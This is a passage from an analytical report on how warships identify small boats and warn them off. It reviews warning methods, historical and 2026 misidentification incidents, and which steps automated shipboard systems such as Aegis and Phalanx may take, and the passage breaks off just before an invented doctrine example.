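**Maneuver.** Turning the ship can produce better evidence than any signal, because a boat has to change course to keep heading for the ship. If 90% of attackers but only 5% of harmless boats follow two successive turns, a boat that follows both goes from a 7% to a 58% probability of being an attacker. Turning away also gains time. A destroyer moving away at 25 knots from a 40-knot boat cuts the closing rate to 15 knots, so the boat needs 16 minutes instead of six to close by four miles. A ship in a narrow channel, or one escorting a slow tanker, may not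 be able to maneuver this way.

Flares and flash-bangs can make a warning more noticeable. In a drill at the Yokosuka naval base in Japan, sailors on the USS *Blue Ridge* fired flares, explosives on parachutes and a new flash-bang device at an approaching boat (Stars and Stripes, *Navy tests unambiguous devices to warn unwelcome craft*). But flares are also a standard distress signal. *Alternatives to Pyrotechnic Distress Signals* (Lewandowski, 2015) describes Coast Guard research on electric lights to replace them. A fisherman who sees a flare may therefore come closer to help, so an approach after a flare is weaker evidence of hostile intent than it looks.

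A directional loudspeaker can warn an approaching boat with a piercing tone or a recorded order. A 40-knot boat takes about 20 seconds to cross the quarter mile where speech is intelligible, so a 30-second message is too long. A laser dazzler produces glare that makes it hard to look towards the ship. A driver who turns away has probably understood the warning, but one who keeps coming may be determined to attack or may be too dazzled to see where to steer.

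The crew fires warning shots into the water, normally ahead of the boat. If the skipper sees the splashes and keeps approaching, that is strong evidence of hostile intent, though not proof. But a skipper in a low, fast-moving boat may miss the splashes, or mistake the shots for an attack and panic. A few seconds can matter most at this step, as Sikandar's estimate shows.

Disabling fire aimed only at the engine is harder to use on a skiff than on a merchant ship, because the skipper sits right beside the outboard motor. If the boat stops, the defending ship's crew has time to look and call again, and people aboard the boat can raise their hands or wave. Gentler ways of stopping boats have been slow to reach useful range. Marine Link's *Non-Lethall Weapon to Stop Small Boats* (2009) describes a demonstration of a net that a helicopter drops in a boat's path to foul the propeller. Microwave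 devices had an effective range of only 5 to 10 metres when Defense Media Network reviewed them.

After lethal fire, any evidence from the boat comes too late to change the captain's decision. Even the debris may not show whether the boat was hostile. In September 2026, CENTCOM said it had destroyed two small Iranian boats trying to take a US drone vessel, while Iranian state media reported an attack on two fishing boats that left fishermen missing (Toropin, 2026, *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*).

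A captain doesn't have to go through all these steps if there isn't time. *Effectiveness of Non-Lethal Capabilities in a Maritime Environment* (Sickinger, 2006) quotes US policy, which does not require forces to use non-lethal weapons first.

### Why a fisherman may not answer

Small fishing boats often have no VHF radio. A skipper who has one may keep it on the channel his friends use, or may not understand English. Warships commonly address an unknown boat by its position, course and speed, so a skipper without a chart plotter may not realize the call is for him. In the Gulf in 2026, skippers may also worry about who else is listening on an open channel.

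The skipper may also miss the other signals. An outboard motor a metre behind him can drown out a horn or a loudspeaker. During the day he may not notice a searchlight, especially if he is facing aft to work his gear.

He may also understand the warning but be unable to obey it quickly. A boat with a net in the water can't turn sharply without risking the net or fouling its own propeller, and cutting the net loose could cost a family its income. The collision rules generally require a powered ship to keep out of the way of a vessel fishing with gear that restricts its movement, so he may expect the destroyer to turn first.

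Several unanswered warnings can have the same cause. A skipper who can't hear the radio over his engine probably won't hear the horn or the loudspeaker either, so three silences may be little more evidence of an attack than one. If one silence multiplies the odds that a vessel is attacking by 1.6, three would multiply them by about four only if they were independent. A crew learns more by switching to a different kind of signal, such as shining a light or turning the ship, than by repeating a call.

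### Evidence on how people read warnings

Sickinger, then a US Navy lieutenant, ran a large simulation of this sequence. In it, a warship entering Norfolk, Virginia, met suicide boats, ordinary traffic and a group of fishing boats with attackers hidden among them. The ship could use an acoustic hailer, a laser dazzler and warning munitions, and it fired lethal weapons at any boat that ignored enough warnings or came within 100 yards. Sickinger varied 33 inputs, including the range of the devices and the fear and aggression of the people in the boats.

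Sickinger concluded that non-lethal devices were extremely effective at separating threats from harmless boats. The first device used mattered most for deterring boats that weren't on suicide missions. The hailer worked much better when each use took less than 30 seconds against hostile boats, or less than a minute against neutral and loitering ones. None of the devices deterred attackers who waited among the fishing boats until the warship was close.

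The main conclusion partly follows from the model's assumptions. Sickinger made neutral boats easier to deter than hostile ones, and the simulation treated a boat as more suspicious each time it ignored a warning. If real fishermen miss warnings for the reasons above, the same rule would make them look more suspicious too. Sickinger acknowledged that there were few or no data on how boats reacted to the new devices, and therefore varied the inputs over wide ranges. The simulation left out turning the ship, which Sickinger considered an effective way to determine intent, though not always possible in a restricted channel.

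Trials with real equipment have mostly tested the devices rather than whether people understand the warnings. The Coast Guard put three of its combined light, loudspeaker and laser systems into service around Miami, and HSToday reports positive early feedback from the field. The *Blue Ridge* drill used a boat that was participating in the exercise. Neither account shows how often skippers who weren't expecting a warning understood it.

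Better evidence comes from military checkpoints on land, where soldiers faced a similar problem. On 31 March 2003, a van near Najaf, Iraq, did not stop after verbal warnings, and US troops who knew about a recent suicide bombing opened fire, killing seven women and children (LeVine and Rutigliano). Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq* summarizes Thomas Gregory's 2019 study of 154 declassified incident reports, which found that soldiers could take ordinary acts, such as driving too fast or drifting into the wrong lane, as signs of hostile intent.

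Clearer warnings seem to have helped at checkpoints. DSIAC's *Developing Non-Lethal Weapons*, from a Pentagon information service, says that some drivers did not understand the earlier warnings and that dazzling lasers reduced checkpoint shootings. It also says that non-lethal weapons helped crews judge the intentions of small-boat operators near US ships, but it gives no figures for either claim. *Gaming Intermediate Force Capabilities* describes NATO studies and exercises that also found such weapons can give soldiers more time to decide. These findings make it plausible that better warnings save lives at sea, but a driver can stop a car in seconds and usually knows what a checkpoint is, while a fisherman may not know that a warship has set a boundary around itself.

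Warships might not use non-lethal devices even where they would help. Romita Grocholski and colleagues found that the Pentagon's focus on lethal weapons was among the greatest obstacles to their use, along with limited supplies and competing demands on training time.

### Which steps a machine can take alone

The cost threshold can help decide what to automate. A mistaken radio call does very little harm, so C_w is close to zero, and software could reasonably call almost any unidentified boat closing on the ship, in several languages, as soon as it had a track. In the time budget above, making the calls while the crew pointed the camera would save a minute.

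Even low-risk warnings have drawbacks. If software hails hundreds of harmless boats a day, it will crowd a radio channel that people need for emergencies, and local skippers may learn to ignore it. The crew could then infer even less from a skipper's silence. The horn and searchlight also suit automation, with limits on how often the software repeats them.

In a 2012 US Navy experiment off Virginia, uncrewed boats used an acoustic hailer, a dazzling laser and flash-bang munitions in response to predefined kinds of threatening behavior by intruding vessels. The boats worked in autonomous and semi-autonomous modes and completed more than 100 successful runs in a week, according to *Navy Equips Unmanned Boats with Non-Lethal Weapons* (2012). This shows that a machine can carry out a sequence of warnings, but not that it can judge how a vessel responds to them. The account doesn't include a definition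 of success or a count of how often the boats warned the wrong vessel.

Lasers and flash-bangs need more caution than a radio call, because a dazzled skipper in a crowded channel could hit another boat. A person should probably approve the use of these devices unless the area is clear. Fully automating the ship's turns is also risky, because the software would have to account for shallow water, nearby traffic and any ships under escort. It may be better for the software to propose a turn and let the officer on watch order it.

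Warning shots, disabling fire and lethal fire can each kill someone or start a fight if used by mistake. The base-rate calculation shows why a flag from the motion checks alone can't justify any of them. Some equipment makes it easy to move from a warning to an attack. Marine Link reported that the operator of the experimental laser on the USS *Ponce* could dazzle, disable or destroy a target with one video-game-style controller. If software controls such a weapon, permission to dazzle a target should not include permission to disable or destroy it.

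Software that gives the warnings should also record how the people aboard the boat could have seen or heard each one. The message "Three warnings ignored" could mislead a captain if the boat had no known radio, was beyond the range of the searchlight and was running a loud engine when the horn sounded.

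## What happened when warships met small boats they could not identify

In March 2008, a small boat approached a ship under contract to the US Navy near the Suez Canal. It kept coming after the ship's security team called out in Arabic, fired a flare and fired warning shots. A man in the boat died. He had come to sell goods to the crew. Crews have also mistaken attackers for civilians. In Aden in October 2000, sailors on the destroyer USS *Cole* reportedly waved back at the men who were about to blow up a boat beside their ship.

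The table lists eight encounters from before 2026.

| Encounter | Outcome | Known range or time | Warnings | Dead or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian fleet, North Sea, 1904 | Fired on civilians | Target about 2 nautical miles away, 10 to 12 minutes of firing | None recorded | 2 |
| *Global Patriot*, Suez, March 2008 | Fired on civilians | Warning shots 20 to 30 yards ahead of the boat | Bullhorn, flare, warning shots | 1 |
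| INS *Tabar*, Gulf of Aden, November 2008 | Sank a hijacked trawler | About ten hours after the hijacking | Repeated calls to stop | 15 |
| USNS *Rappahannock*, off Dubai, 2012 | Fired on civilians | 23 metres at the closest, under two minutes in all | Laser and warning shots, though the boat's crew denied it | 1 |
| USS *Cole*, Aden, 2000 | Attack succeeded | Beside the ship | None reported | 17 |
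| USS *Firebolt*, off Iraq, 2004 | Dhow blew up near a boarding team | Close to the team's boat | None reported | 3 |
| *Al Madinah*, Red Sea, 2017 | Attack succeeded | Boat hit the stern | Unknown | 2 |
| Three US warships, Strait of Hormuz, January 2008 | Held fire | 200 yards at the closest | Warnings during the approach | 0 |

### Shots at civilians

In October 1904 a Russian fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. The U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905) includes the report of an international commission that later investigated what happened there. The Russian admiral, Zinovy Rozhestvensky, had received many warnings about Japanese torpedo boats but could not verify the warnings. One evening the supply ship *Kamchatka*, which had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish vessel and other unknown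 ships. It then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. The admiral estimated that those boats could catch up with him at about one in the morning.

At about one, his division came up to some thirty British trawlers near the Dogger Bank, a shallow fishing ground. The trawlers' crews sent up a green rocket to signal which way to fish. Lookouts then saw a vessel without lights that seemed to be heading for them, and in the searchlight they took it for a torpedo boat. The admiral ordered his ships to fire. Soon afterwards he recognized a trawler directly ahead and signaled the squadron not to fire on trawlers, but the shooting continued for ten to twelve minutes. It killed two fishermen, wounded six others and sank a trawler. Several shells also hit the Russian cruiser *Aurora*.

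Most of the commissioners concluded that there had been no torpedo boats and that the admiral was not justified in opening fire. The Russian commissioner disagreed. The commission thought the first target might have been the *Aurora*, seen from behind with no lights showing. The fleet's standing orders let the officer of the watch fire on his own initiative at an evident and imminent attack from ahead, and the majority considered these orders reasonable in wartime. The orders couldn't prevent the mistake, because the officers applied them to false reports and a misread silhouette.

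Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers earlier that night. Its admiral, Fölkersam, shone a searchlight on the nearest ones at close range, saw that they were harmless and sailed on. His crews belonged to the same fleet and shared its fears of attack, though they may have viewed the *Kamchatka*'s message differently. Taking a closer look before deciding was probably much of the reason they did not fire.

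The *Global Patriot*, the ship at Suez, was a civilian transport with a Navy security team aboard. On the evening of 24 March 2008, traders' boats approached it as it waited to enter the canal. American Forces Press Service's *Officials Express Regret Over Death in Suez Canal Incident* (2008) reports that two boats turned away after warnings but a third kept coming. According to the US embassy, quoted in Taipei Times (2008), a native Arabic speaker told the boats through a bullhorn to turn away, and the team then fired a flare and two sets of warning shots.

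Mohammed Fouad, a 27-year-old father of two, died, although the embassy also said that all the shots had entered the water and the ship at first reported no casualties. Officials called his death an apparent result of the warning shots, so the team may have killed him without deciding to fire at the boat. His brother said that traders normally know to keep away from military vessels, but that the *Global Patriot* looked like a civilian ship. A trader who took it for a merchant ship may have thought that being told to go away meant only that the crew didn't want to buy anything.

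The American inquiry partly blamed the ship's schedule. The ship had received conflicting information about its arrival time, so it came early and had to wait where traders could reach it. A Fifth Fleet spokesman called this a significant contributing factor, according to Daily News Egypt's *US Suez shooting probe blames ship's wrong arrival time*. A correct timetable might have prevented the encounter. The United States apologized to the family and paid them 750,000 Egyptian pounds, about $140,000, and the family agreed not to sue. Daily News Egypt's *US compensates family of Egyptian killed in Suez* reports that the dead man's brother-in-law said he felt pressured to accept.

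On 18 November 2008, the Indian frigate *Tabar* sank what its navy called a pirate mother ship in the Gulf of Aden. Marine Link's *Indian Navy Encounters Pirate Mother Ship* (2008) carries the Indian defence ministry's account. The vessel was towing two speedboats and matched a description in piracy bulletins. When the *Tabar* told it to stop, somebody aboard threatened to blow up the frigate. Men with guns and rocket-propelled grenades walked the deck. According to the ministry, the vessel fired first, the *Tabar* fired back in self-defense, and explosions followed.

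The vessel was the *Ekawat Nava 5*, a Thai-owned trawler that pirates had seized that morning. Its crew of 16 was still aboard. A week after the sinking, PortNews' *Official* (2008) reported one crew member dead, 14 missing and one survivor, a Cambodian sailor whom fishermen had picked up four days later. An Indian navy spokesman admitted that pirates might have hijacked the ship but defended the decision to fire, saying, "Only after we were fired upon did we fire."

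If that is right, the *Tabar*'s captain judged intent correctly but still didn't know who was on board. Sirichai-Ekawat, managing director of the trawler's company, says in *Indian warship sinks fishing vessel Ekawatnava 5* that the company reported the hijacking to the International Maritime Bureau, which collects piracy reports, and that navies in the area then received the trawler's identity, photograph and position. Because about ten hours passed between the hijacking and the sinking, he thinks it impossible that the *Tabar*'s crew had not heard. But he had lost a ship and most of its crew, which may have affected his judgment. Buncombe (2008) also notes in *Pirate 'mother ship' sunk by India was Thai trawler* that the Indian Navy had no direct links with the Bureau, so the warning may not have reached the frigate.

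Sirichai-Ekawat also disputes the ministry's claim that ammunition on board caused the explosions. He says the *Tabar*'s shots hit the fuel tank. Based on questioning the survivor, he also says the frigate's sailors saw the pirates using the captive crew as human shields at dawn and came back to fire in the evening. If this is true, the attack was a deliberate choice rather than a mistake about who was aboard. The published statements don't prove it, and they don't include the frigate's logbook, which he asked the Indian Navy to release.

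The *Rappahannock* case most closely resembles the problem of the destroyer in the Gulf of Oman. On the afternoon of 16 July 2012, the American refueling ship was about ten miles off the port of Jebel Ali when a 15-metre fishing boat approached its bow at more than 28 knots. Sailors warned the boat with a laser, then fired warning shots from a heavy machine gun. A gunner opened fire on the boat moments before the order came. The shots killed one Indian fisherman and wounded three others. *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2013) reports that the gunner told investigators he didn't know what damage the ship would have suffered if he had held fire.

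The Navy's investigation concluded that the team had followed the rules of engagement, because the boat's speed, apparent collision course and failure to respond made it reasonable to infer hostile intent. The whole event took less than two minutes, which the Navy gave as the reason the team had not used other warnings. At 28 knots, a boat covers about 0.93 nautical miles in two minutes, so, leaving aside the ship's own speed, the boat was already inside the one-mile limit of the earlier examples when the event began.

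CENTCOM's *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (2012), the first American statement, said the crew "repeatedly attempted" to turn the boat away from a "deliberate approach". gCaptain's *U.S. Navy to Deal With Fishermen Shooting Fallout* (2012) reported that the boat had also ignored verbal and radio warnings. The investigation later highlighted only the laser and the shots. The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai* reported that the fishing boat's crew insisted there had been no warning. Both accounts may be sincere, since a laser is hard to notice in afternoon sunlight and tracer rounds are easy to miss from a fast, noisy boat.

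Dubai's police chief said the boat had been on its proper course and posed no danger, and called the decision to shoot a "clear misjudgment". The Navy investigated without help from the United Arab Emirates, so neither side's finding drew on all the witnesses and records. Afterwards the Fifth Fleet arranged more escorts for ships heading into port and worked with local officials to hand out leaflets in Arabic, Urdu, Tamil, Hindi and Malayalam. The leaflets told boat crews to keep away from naval vessels and explained lasers, flares and warning shots. This was a sensible response, although there seems to be no published evidence of how many skippers read the leaflets.

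### Attacks the crews did not stop

The USS *Cole* was refueling in Aden, Yemen, on 12 October 2000 when a small boat full of explosives blew up next to it, killing 17 sailors and wounding 39. *Terrorist Attack on USS Cole* (Perl and O'Rourke, 2001) says the ship was at the second of four levels of heightened readiness, which includes specific measures against small boats. General Tommy Franks, who led US forces in the region, told the Senate that there had been no specific threat information about Yemen or the port.

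The boat gave the sentries little reason to react. An editorial in the Bangor Daily News says that it arrived alone, more than two hours after the destroyer had tied up and about 45 minutes into refueling, when the boats that had helped with mooring were long gone. The Navy at first gave a different sequence of events and corrected it after a newspaper asked questions. *Cole Probe Raises Security Questions*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that several sailors later said the crew had taken few special steps apart from posting sentries with rifles.

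Accounts of the Navy's investigation differ on whether the crew could have prevented the attack. The investigation concluded that the captain had not carried out about 30 of the 62 protective measures in the ship's plan. Many were irrelevant in Aden, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tragedy Update* (2001) reports that at least 11 might have prevented the attack or reduced the harm, including identifying small craft as they approached and having fire hoses ready for boats that didn't properly identify themselves. Perl and O'Rourke, by contrast, write that the investigation found the attack would have succeeded even if the crew had followed every procedure.

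The difference may come from the Navy's review. Admiral Robert Natter, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, rejected part of the investigation and decided that nobody should be punished. The head of the Navy agreed with him that the captain had acted reasonably given his assessment of the situation, according to a Navy release in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. That judgment was about blame, and it is compatible with the view that a hose and a shouted question would have given the sentries a response between waving and shooting.

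On 24 April 2004, the patrol ship *Firebolt* was guarding an Iraqi oil terminal in the northern Gulf when a dhow came too near. Seven people went in an inflatable boat to inspect it, as a cautious captain would want. The dhow exploded, killing two Navy sailors and a member of the Coast Guard and wounding the other four. Stars and Stripes' *USS Firebolt sailors remembered a decade later* (2014) reports that two more boats blew up 16 minutes later.

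American accounts disagree about what the team thought the dhow was. In the declassified Navy report that Stars and Stripes cites, the team was clearing several fishing dhows from a restricted area when one of them turned abruptly towards it. A later U.S. Navy account describes one suspicious dhow that sped towards the terminal once its crew realized the team was after it. Campbell quotes an admiral who said in a speech that the team planned to bring water and charts to a fellow mariner who had strayed.

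The time is uncertain too. CENTCOM's *Two Crewmembers Killed, Four Wounded in Arabian Gulf Oil Terminal Attacks* (2004) says that coalition forces saw the dhow approaching at about 5 p.m., but the admiral said the team made its trip shortly after sundown. The lesson depends on these details. If the dhow turned on a team doing a routine job, the team had almost no warning. If the dhow headed for the terminal, the team had evidence of hostile intent, chose to block its way, and may have saved the people on the terminal.

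On 30 January 2017 an explosive boat hit the stern of the Saudi frigate *Al Madinah* in the Red Sea and killed two sailors. The Saudi-led coalition said three suicide boats had attacked the ship, while the Houthis said they had fired a missile. The commander of the US Fifth Fleet later said the boat was a remote-controlled drone. If he was right, the coalition wrongly believed even after the attack that the boat had a crew. It is unclear how far away the boats were when the frigate's crew first saw them, or what the crew did to stop them. Seven years later, the guards on the *Tutor* also had to judge whether anyone was aboard a boat.

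### Holding fire in the Strait of Hormuz

On 6 January 2008, five Iranian Revolutionary Guard patrol boats approached three US warships in the Strait of Hormuz and came within 200 yards of one. At 40 knots, a boat covers that distance in about nine seconds. The boats dropped packages into the water, and a voice on the radio said "I am coming at you" and warned that the ship would explode. The captain of the destroyer *Hopper* said the boats turned away while his crew was working through its planned warnings, before the crew needed to shoot. Pentagon officials said the ships had been about to open fire.

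Much of the alarming evidence turned out to be weak. The crews of the ships in front had seen that the packages were light, floating objects and hadn't reported them as a danger. The radio recording lacked the background noise expected from an open speedboat, and Persian speakers said the accent didn't sound Iranian. The voice may have belonged to a heckler well known to sailors in the Gulf. The Pentagon had recorded the voice separately from the video and combined the two for release. Iran called the encounter routine and said the recording was fabricated.

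Armed boats of a hostile force were circling at close range, objects were in the water and somebody had announced an attack by radio. A captain who had fired would have appeared to have a strong case. But anyone with a radio can speak on an open channel, so the crew should have given the threat little weight unless they could tell which boat it came from.

Good judgment only partly explains the outcome. The boats turned away first, and if they had kept coming for a few more seconds, the same careful crews might have fired. The captains also knew whose boats these were, which the *Rappahannock*'s gunner did not, so they only had to judge what the boats were doing.

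Warning shots have also ended encounters with the Guard without a reported casualty. In December 2007 the USS *Whidbey Island* fired warning shots at a small Iranian boat, which then retreated. In a later case that International Crisis Group describes, three of the Guard's fast attack craft ignored several warnings from American ships but moved off after the *Firebolt* fired warning shots. The Guard's crews know what a warship is and what its shots mean, so these cases are weaker evidence of how a fisherman would react.

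### The disputed cases of 2026

The war that began in February 2026 has produced many more such incidents, but the public evidence comes mostly from the two sides. The first confirmed deaths of merchant sailors in the American blockade were on 9 June, when a US aircraft fired precision munitions into the engine room of the tanker *Settebello* in the Gulf of Oman. Three Indian crew members died, and rescuers saved 21 others. CENTCOM said the ship was trying to carry Iranian oil through the blockade and its crew had repeatedly failed to follow instructions.

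The ship's manager, IOS Marine, denied all of this. It said that the tanker had been stationary for about ten days and had no connection with Iran, and that no warning or communication "was ever successfully established" before the strike (Schuler, 2026, *Ship Manager Demands International Probe Into Fatal U.S. Attack on Tanker*).

Independent evidence supports CENTCOM's account of the ship's past. TankerTrackers.com, which follows oil shipments, said the *Settebello* had carried Iranian oil for at least five years. Windward, another tracking firm, listed six changes of flag in six years, a fraudulent registry and repeated false AIS positions near an Iranian port. IOS Marine did not specifically address this history.

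None of it shows whether the crew received a warning. The company's wording would be true even if American forces had called many times and nobody had answered. CENTCOM's account could be true even if the crew never heard the calls, because a crew that doesn't hear an order still fails to follow it. Recordings of the calls and the ship's radio log would help. Satellite images could test the claim that the tanker had not moved for ten days.

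The strike also weakens the idea that disabling fire is a mild step, because people work in engine rooms and an aircrew can't count them from a heat image of the hull.

On 10 October a US fighter jet disabled the propulsion of the *Ocean Molica*, a Panama-flagged cargo ship also known as the *Arika Sun*. Schuler reports that, according to CENTCOM, the crew had ignored repeated warnings while trying to break the blockade. The report includes no account from the crew or owner and does not mention casualties. The *Settebello* case looked much the same before anyone had contradicted CENTCOM, so it is too early to call this one a clean success.

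US forces had destroyed the suspected spotter dhow four days earlier, after taking off its crew. CENTCOM announced this only on 14 October and did not disclose how it destroyed the vessel. Removing the crew ensured that a wrong judgment would not kill civilians. It also left witnesses who could say what the dhow had been doing, though any who had worked for the Guard would have a reason to deny it. CENTCOM said it was still arranging to send the crew home.

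On 31 October Iranian state television quoted a provincial official as saying that an American attack on a fishing boat in the Strait of Hormuz had wounded two fishermen and left two missing. Later that day it said the missing men, from the island of Qeshm, had been found, but didn't give their condition. The New Indian Express' *Iran says fishermen found after accusing US of attack in Hormuz* (2026) carried both statements from the news agency AFP, which had asked CENTCOM for comment.

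The correction makes the report a little more credible, since a broadcaster inventing victims would not have needed to find them. It doesn't establish who hit the boat. According to Iran, mines had set several tankers on fire in the area that week. Survivors can also be wrong about who caused an explosion at sea.

The two accounts from 29 November are harder to reconcile. Newsweek reported that CENTCOM said it had struck one of the Guard's uncrewed boats as the boat tried to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and that it released video of the boat moments before its destruction. Iran's regular army said that a US drone had hit a fishing boat with three people aboard at about 3:30 that morning off Sirik, a coastal county near the strait. FleetLeaks, a site that collects reports on shipping, wrote in *US Drone Strikes Fishing Boat Off Iran's Hormozgan Province* (2026) that two of the three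 people went to hospital and that the boat's owner was missing.

It is not known whether the accounts concern the same boat, since they share little more than the date and general area. Knowing the time and exact position of the American strike might rule that out or make it much more likely.

If there was only one boat, the two sides disagree about whether anyone was on it. Either US forces mistook a crewed fishing boat for an uncrewed minelayer, or the Iranian account of the passengers is false. If there were two boats, CENTCOM could be right about the minelayer and the fishermen could still have come under fire elsewhere. Video may not settle this, because figures on deck could be dummies like those the Houthis have used, and people could be lying down or under cover on a deck that looks empty.

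CENTCOM had not responded to the fishing-boat report when FleetLeaks published its article. FleetLeaks sees a pattern in the silence but also writes that Washington normally issues a statement when its operations harm civilians. If so, the silence would be mild evidence that no such harm had occurred, though so soon after the event it is probably weak evidence either way. CENTCOM did give its version in September, when the two sides disagreed about two small boats near an American drone vessel, but the identity of those boats also remained unsettled.

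### What the cases share

In most of these encounters, the crew's expectations affected its judgment as much as what it saw. The Russian admiral was expecting torpedo boats at one in the morning and thought he saw one. The *Tabar*'s crew had a description of a mother ship and met a vessel that fitted it. A Navy spokesman cited the attacks on the *Cole* and the *Firebolt* to explain the rules behind the *Rappahannock* shooting. The *Cole*'s crew, by contrast, had received no specific warning, and its sentries apparently took the approaching boat for a friendly one.

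In terms of the earlier calculation, these crews began with different starting odds. Basing those odds on intelligence is reasonable if the intelligence is accurate, but the *Kamchatka*'s message came from a frightened crew that had been shooting at passing ships. One false report like that can raise the odds more than any later radar track or camera picture will lower them. A captain, or the software that combines the evidence, needs to keep track of where each report came from and whether anybody has confirmed it.

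The harmless boats that drew fire looked more dangerous than some of the attackers. The fishing boat off Dubai approached at over 28 knots on an apparent collision course, and the trader at Suez kept coming despite three kinds of warning. The men who bombed the *Cole* reportedly waved, and the dhow near the *Firebolt* was, in one account, among several others that were fishing. Reifschneider's closing-rate check would very likely have flagged the fishing boat off Dubai. It would have missed the bombers' boat in Aden if it came in slowly, but the accounts don't give its speed.

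Disputes about warnings also recur. In the *Rappahannock* and *Settebello* cases, American forces say they gave warnings, and people on the other side say they received none. At Suez, nobody seems to dispute the bullhorn warning, but the trader may have misunderstood what kind of ship it came from. The published findings mainly cover the warnings the sailors sent and include little about what the people in the boats could have seen or heard.

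Approaching to identify a boat has had mixed results. It saved the trawlers that Fölkersam's division passed, but three of the seven people who went out to the dhow near the *Firebolt* died when it exploded. The Russian ships could inspect a trawler by searchlight from behind armor, while the *Firebolt*'s team had to take an open inflatable within range of the blast.

First accounts have been unreliable on all sides. The *Global Patriot* reported no casualties, India announced the sinking of a mother ship, and the Navy had to revise its account of the *Cole*. The radio threat of January 2008 probably didn't come from the boats in the video. Iran's missing fishermen turned up within hours. Most of these errors look like confusion rather than lies, but they are a good reason to give little weight to any first-day statement, including the two from 29 November.

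### What the record leaves out

These encounters don't give an error rate, because almost nobody records the ones that end well. The Fölkersam episode came to light through an inquiry into a shooting that his ships took no part in. The two boats that turned away at Suez are on record because someone in a third boat died. US officials disclosed the *Whidbey Island*'s warning shots of December 2007 only in the following month, during the argument over the Strait of Hormuz, and the public might otherwise never have learned of them.

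A partial count exists for larger ships in the blockade of 2026. By mid-October, CENTCOM said it had turned back 135 vessels and disabled four since 14 July, so about 3% of those 139 ships came under disabling fire. CENTCOM separately counted ten tankers linked to the Guard that it had destroyed. These figures come from one side and don't show how many of the decisions were right. No comparable count exists for skiffs and dhows.

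The missing cases can also mislead readers about which boats are dangerous. Suppose 100 attackers and 10,000 harmless boats approach a ship over several years. Ninety of the attackers and 1,000 of the harmless boats come in fast. The crew stops every fast boat and lets every slow one through.

| | Fast, so the crew stops them | Slow, so the crew lets them through |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 90 | 10 |
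| Harmless boats | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Suppose an attacker is nine times as likely as a harmless boat to approach fast, and a crew stops every fast boat and ignores every slow one. The crew's mistakes might then involve 1,000 harmless boats, all fast, and ten attackers, all slow. Somebody who studied only those mistakes would take speed as a sign of innocence. The contrast between the fishermen off Dubai and the men who waved at the *Cole* may partly reflect this kind of selection, because fast attackers whom a crew stopped and slow fishermen whom it ignored mostly don't become famous cases. Software trained on famous cases could learn the same wrong lesson.

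Few people can check wartime claims. The side that fired has military reasons to keep its radar tracks and video secret. Any survivors may be with the other side, which has political reasons to present them all as fishermen. Wreckage sinks, and reporters can't easily reach the middle of a strait where ships are hitting mines.

A fuller investigation would resemble the 1904 inquiry, for which Britain and Russia agreed to an international commission. The commission heard British fishermen as well as Russian officers and published its disagreements. Even then, the commissioners lacked the details to say for certain what the Russian ships had fired at. After the 2008 incident at Suez, both houses of Egypt's parliament demanded an Egyptian investigation, but the published findings came from the American investigation. IOS Marine asked for an international investigation two days after the strike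 on the *Settebello*.

A navy that investigates itself has the best access to the evidence, but it usually examines whether its sailors followed the rules. The *Rappahannock* report cleared everyone involved, and that finding may well be correct. But the boat was a fishing boat, so a count of how often crews misjudge small craft would have to include the case as a false alarm.

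## Automated shipboard weapons and their identification errors

On the *Rappahannock*, a sailor aimed a machine gun at the fishing boat and pulled the trigger. Cruisers and destroyers also carry weapons that can detect, track and shoot at a target without anyone ordering each shot. Navies built them mainly to stop missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to discuss how to respond.

### From a radar track to a shot

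Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers every step "from detection to kill", according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Its main radar can follow more than 100 targets while searching for new ones and guiding missiles. Software called command and decision keeps an identity for each track, such as friendly, unknown or hostile, and helps the crew rank the threats. Weapons control software then matches a threat to a weapon and works out when to fire.

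An aircraft's identity can come from an operator, another ship over a data link, or *identification friend or foe* (IFF). An IFF set sends a coded radio signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply in a secure military code is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder or the ship's IFF set may be broken.

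Phalanx is a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun with its own radars and computer. It looks for contacts that are approaching fast, tracks the most threatening one and fires. It then measures where its shells are going and corrects its aim. The radars measure a contact's motion but don't establish who owns it. *Aegis Modernization Program*, from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), lists Phalanx among the components of the current Aegis combat system.

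### Who can stop an engagement

Public documents describe three modes but not the exact settings. The table gives their usual meaning.

| Mode | What the software does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks contacts and calculates aim | Chooses the target and orders each shot |
| Semiautomatic | Recommends a target and a weapon | Approves or refuses |
| Automatic | Fires when a contact meets preset conditions | Sets the conditions, watches and can intervene |

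Automated systems have long tracked targets while leaving the decision to attack to people. CNAS (2021), a Washington research organization, describes an American air-defense network of the late 1950s that built tracks from many radars and showed operators which defenses could reach each target. The operators then ordered the attack. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a later ship system that can either display a recommendation to operators or, in automatic mode, fire weapons, jam an incoming missile's radar or launch decoys.

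Crews control the automatic functions with doctrine statements. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' combat manuals, requires the manuals to explain how crews enter doctrine to select and adjust automated reactions. The manuals must also cover the capabilities of all three modes in several kinds of warfare, including combat with surface vessels, but this doesn't show that any ship fires on boats automatically.

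A crew can leave a weapon in automatic mode and still block it with a *hold fire* order. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* had one of its Phalanx guns set this way in July 1988, when the captain turned a key to launch two missiles at an airliner. Once a weapon is free to fire, the time to intervene may be very short. *Shielding U.S. Warships*, a 1991 Los Angeles Times diagram of ship defenses, shows Phalanx engaging at one mile. A missile flying at 600 knots covers a nautical mile in six seconds, so a sailor who needs four seconds to recognize a mistake has two left to act.

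### A rule that an airliner could satisfy

Here is an invented doctrine statement for air defense:

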